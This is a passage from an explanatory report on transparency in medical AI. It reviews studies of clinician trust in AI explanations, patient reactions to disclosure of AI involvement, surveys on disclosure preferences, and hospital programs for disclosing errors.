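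Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after reaching their own. People who saw it first were more likely to defer to the AI completely, meaning that they were right only when it was. Among doctors who got written reasons, the share who did so was 19 percentage points higher. But with 153 doctors spread over eight versions of the experiment, that is a difference of three or four doctors, and the order made no difference to final accuracy in either group. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first is a sensible precaution, and takes little extra effort if they would have written one down anyway, but this study gives it only modest support.

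### What most explanation studies leave out

Specialists have had better results with explanations designed for them. *Dermatologist-like* systems justify a melanoma diagnosis with the features that dermatologists themselves look for. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), these explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses, but the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone, and the gain did not depend on their experience.

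Few studies of explanations are rigorous. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, classed only eight studies, about 16 percent, as having a low risk of bias. Not all of those eight tested whether trust was deserved. One surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave heat maps high ratings for trust, although the same kind of explanation did not protect Jabbour's clinicians from a biased model. In another study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy alone, 87.7 percent with AI and 88.5 percent with AI and a heat map, so nearly all of the gain came from the AI's prediction.

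Some experiments can't detect misplaced trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, as the researchers acknowledge, so a person who followed the advice blindly would get a perfect score. Ghassemi, who later helped to lead the skin study, warned in 2021 that explanations could give doctors false reassurance. Experiments that include wrong advice support this warning more than the others do.

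Model cards have had far less of this kind of testing, though it would not be hard to do. Researchers could show half of a group of doctors a line from the card, such as a warning that a score performs badly in dialysis patients, and then count how often each half overruled the score for patients on dialysis and for everyone else. If the warning worked, doctors who saw it would overrule the score more often than those who didn't, but only for dialysis patients. Making doctors warier of every score would be no more useful than having them trust scores too much.

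### Telling patients that AI was involved

Patients seldom see a tool's output, so for them transparency usually means learning that someone used the tool. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same answers to four medical questions, on topics such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. Some people read that a doctor had written the answers, some that an AI chatbot had, and some that a doctor had worked with AI. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had checked and edited them.

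People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when they were labelled as coming from AI, even under a doctor's supervision, but just as easy to understand. The effect was small. A randomly chosen person who saw the "doctor" label would give a higher reliability rating than one who saw the "AI" label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The 1,230 British adults in the second of the two experiments also said they were less willing to follow the advice if AI had been involved.

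Reis and colleagues describe this as a bias against AI, which is fair in that the words were identical. But most people can't judge medical advice by its content and have to go by its source, so preferring a licensed doctor to an unnamed chatbot is not foolish.

In a later study by the same team, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults saw an invented advertisement for a family doctor. One version did not mention AI, and the others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 without AI, 3.32 with AI for administration, and about 3.15 with AI for diagnosis or treatment. Ratings for competence, trustworthiness and empathy were also lower in every AI version, even the one about administration. However, an advertisement is an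 odd place to mention AI for paperwork, and some people may have wondered why a doctor would boast about it.

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, separated the effect of labelling a message's author from the effect of its text. Their 1,455 participants came from a volunteer panel made up almost entirely of past or current patients of Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Each read up to three invented exchanges with a clinic, about a refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote some of the replies and an AI model wrote the others. The researchers randomly assigned each reply an AI label, a human label or no label, so some labels were false.

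Participants preferred the AI's replies, which were longer and more detailed, by 0.30 points out of 5. They also rated replies labelled as AI-written 0.13 points lower than replies labelled as human-written. This difference was about the same whoever had actually written the reply, so the labels did not help people place more trust in the better replies.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians could not tell AI advice from expert advice better than chance, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written.

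The Duke researchers asked participants to rank five ways of disclosing AI, all written to make patients comfortable. The most popular, which 33 percent ranked first, credited the doctor "with the support of automated tools". A patient could read that wording without realizing that a language model had written the whole draft. A hospital that chose its wording by popularity might therefore meet its duty to disclose while telling patients little about how it used AI.

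### Studies in which openness raised trust

Researchers at Ohio University found that people trusted doctors more when the doctors were more open about using AI, and also had more trust in the AI those doctors used. Semancik (2026), in *Transparency is vital for AI usage in health care, patient-provider relationship*, describes the experiment, which Gaurav Bansal, Vic Matta and Kevin Diaz-Ordonez presented at a conference in May 2025. They gave written scenarios to 655 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Transparency meant the doctor's openness about how the clinic used AI, such as how much the doctor relied on it for a diagnosis, not information about how the model worked.

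Surprisingly, trust stayed the same or fell when the scenarios described a more accurate AI. Bansal suspects that people fear doctors will stop thinking for themselves if AI becomes too good. If so, openness increased trust here without making it better match the AI's reliability, and may have made the match worse in this respect. Bansal cautions against concluding that accuracy is unimportant, and the researchers want to repeat the work in specialist care.

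A larger experiment found nearly the opposite about accuracy. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Michigan State University showed 3,000 American adults pairs of invented visits in which AI helped diagnose a rash, and asked which they would trust and choose. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, reports that the AI's performance mattered most. A clinician's presence, oversight of the tool and disclosure that its training data were representative also raised trust. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reports that certification and FDA approval did too, though its title emphasizes the doctor more than the results do.

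Much of the information that swayed participants appears on a model card, which patients never had a right to see. Participants could also compare two visits, which makes the difference between 85 and 95 percent accuracy easier to judge than when reading about only one. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of the Ohio study.

### Why the results differ

The studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they compared different things.

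| Study | What the researchers varied | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues, 2024 | Whether identical advice carried a doctor's label, an AI label or both | Slightly lower with either AI label |
| Reis and colleagues, 2025 | Whether a doctor's advertisement mentioned AI | Lower with AI |
| Cavalier and colleagues | Whether a reply carried an AI label, a human label or none | Slightly lower with the AI label |
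| Semancik | How open a doctor was about using AI, and how accurate the AI was | Higher with openness, but not with accuracy |
| Wighton | The accuracy and safeguards of AI in two visits that both used it | Higher with accuracy and safeguards |

In the first three studies, the comparison group believed that no AI was involved, or had no reason to think it was. The Duke participants rated unlabeled replies about the same as replies with a human label, which suggests that they assumed a person had written them. In the last two studies, people apparently knew that AI was in use, and the studies varied how much else they learned. Both patterns could hold in the same clinic. Patients who learn for the first time that AI reads their scans may trust the clinic a little less because they had believed something untrue. Patients who already know may trust it more when the doctor explains how the AI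 is used. A hospital that compared satisfaction before and after it began to disclose its use of AI would see only the first effect and might regret disclosing it.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment, people found advice more credible when it was labelled as coming from a nurse rather than from AI, but it mattered more whether the advice matched their expectations. They trusted intuitive advice more, whatever its stated source. Intuition is a poor guide to whether advice is right, especially in medicine. For example, a patient with back pain may do better by moving than by resting.

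All of these patients and members of the public were responding to hypothetical care. The Duke panel came closest to real patients, but its members had volunteered to give feedback, were mostly university graduates and had a median age of 57. A person waiting for a biopsy result might care much more about a label, or might not notice it at all. In the 2024 study by Reis and colleagues, about one in ten people who finished the second experiment could not correctly say afterwards who had supposedly written the advice. The researchers left them out of the results, but a clinic would still be treating patients who missed its notice.

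### What people want and what they do

Surveys show broad support for disclosure. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that 72 percent of American adults, asked in late June 2026, thought it extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them about using AI in their care. Majorities agreed across age, sex, education and ethnic group. However, it is easy to say yes to this question because it involves no trade-off, such as waiting longer for a doctor who avoids AI. It also doesn't cover what people would do once they knew.

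Far fewer people report having been told that AI was used in their care. In February 2026 the Patients Association, a British charity, put the figure at 10 percent. This can't be used to estimate the share of clinics that don't tell patients, since many of the other 90 percent may have had care that involved no AI, and some may have forgotten a sentence on a form. Only the clinics' own records could show how many patients received care involving AI without being notified.

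Britain's National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare gathered views through an open call for evidence. People and organizations choose whether to respond, so those with strong opinions or money at stake are more likely to reply. The responses can reveal problems that officials had not thought of, but counting them would not show how common any opinion is among patients.

People often behave differently from what these answers suggest. Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* describes a survey in which openness to AI in care had fallen, yet 51 percent of adults had used AI to help with important health decisions without consulting a professional. People used it most often to understand symptoms. These findings are compatible, since someone may dislike the idea of a doctor relying on AI and still ask a chatbot about a rash when the alternative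 is a three-week wait. People may also feel differently about a tool they chose and one a clinic chose for them.

The 2024 experiment by Reis and colleagues found a similar gap between what the same people said and what they did. Those who saw an AI label said they were less willing to follow the advice. But when everyone could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced it, 18.5 percent did so for AI, 19.3 percent for a doctor and 22.9 percent for a doctor with AI, differences small enough to be chance. Saving a link is an action, but only a weak sign of what someone will do about chest pain. Hospitals could learn more from what patients do after a real notice than from another survey of their wishes. For example, they could count how many ask for care without AI, cancel an appointment or skip the treatment.

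### Admitting harm to patients

Disclosure after an injury is a harder test of openness because hospitals have often feared that admitting an error would invite a lawsuit. Despite this fear, hospitals with communication-and-resolution programs investigate an injury, tell the patient what they found, apologize if they were at fault, and offer compensation without waiting for a claim.

One of the first hospitals to adopt a policy of disclosing its errors was a VA hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, which did so after losing two expensive malpractice cases in the 1980s. Kraman and Hamm (1999), in *Risk Management: Extreme Honesty May Be the Best Policy*, reported that the hospital handled 88 claims between 1990 and 1996 and paid an average of about $15,600 per claim. Its payments were moderate compared with those of similar VA hospitals, even though it told some families about errors they would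 never have discovered themselves.

The best-known program for disclosing medical errors is at the University of Michigan's health system. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the years before and after the program's introduction in the early 2000s. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to settle a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years, and the average monthly cost of liability fell by more than half.

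This is a before-and-after study of a single health system, so it has the same weaknesses as similar studies of electronic records. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years. A health system that chooses to admit its mistakes may also have been improving its care and its legal team, and either could reduce claims.

Later evidence with a comparison group shows more modest benefits. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compares four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such a program with similar hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes did not clearly change, and liability did not get worse at any of them. These results are enough to answer the fear that honesty ruins hospitals, but they give much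 less reason to expect savings as large as Michigan's.

Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) found in *Outcomes in Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason for Optimism* that 91 percent of events in the Massachusetts program did not qualify for compensation and 5 percent led to a claim or lawsuit. For most patients, then, the program consisted of an investigation and an explanation.

An apology may do less without the rest of the program. Many American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws did not reduce the risk of a malpractice suit, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to face one. An apology may alert patients to an error without telling them what happened or offering anything.

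None of these figures measures trust directly. A patient who accepts an early offer may trust the hospital again or may be too tired to fight it, and a patient without a lawyer may accept too little. *Health Plan Members' Views about Disclosure of Medical Errors* (Mazor, Simon and colleagues, 2004) came closer, although, like the experiments on AI labels, it used imagined care. It asked people to imagine that a doctor had made a mistake in treating them. Full disclosure raised their trust and satisfaction and made them less likely to want a new doctor, but in some of the scenarios they were just as inclined to seek legal advice.

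Software makes such a program harder to run. Staff often don't realize that the record system played a part in the harm, and the maker, who could explain the fault, may have good legal reasons to stay silent. One fault can also affect thousands of people, most of them unharmed. When VA wrote to veterans in 2022 to warn that its new record system might have affected their care, it could not meet with each of them, as the Lexington hospital had with a single family. A letter to everyone reaches patients who would never have known to ask, but it also worries people who were not harmed, as the breast screening letters did in England.

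Since 2014, English law has required NHS trusts to tell patients about incidents that caused them significant harm, whether or not software was involved. The duty begins only when somebody recognizes the harm. For the patients in Spokane whose appointments were lost in a queue, clinicians had to review individual records to recognize it, so a candor program would have had nothing to disclose before that review.
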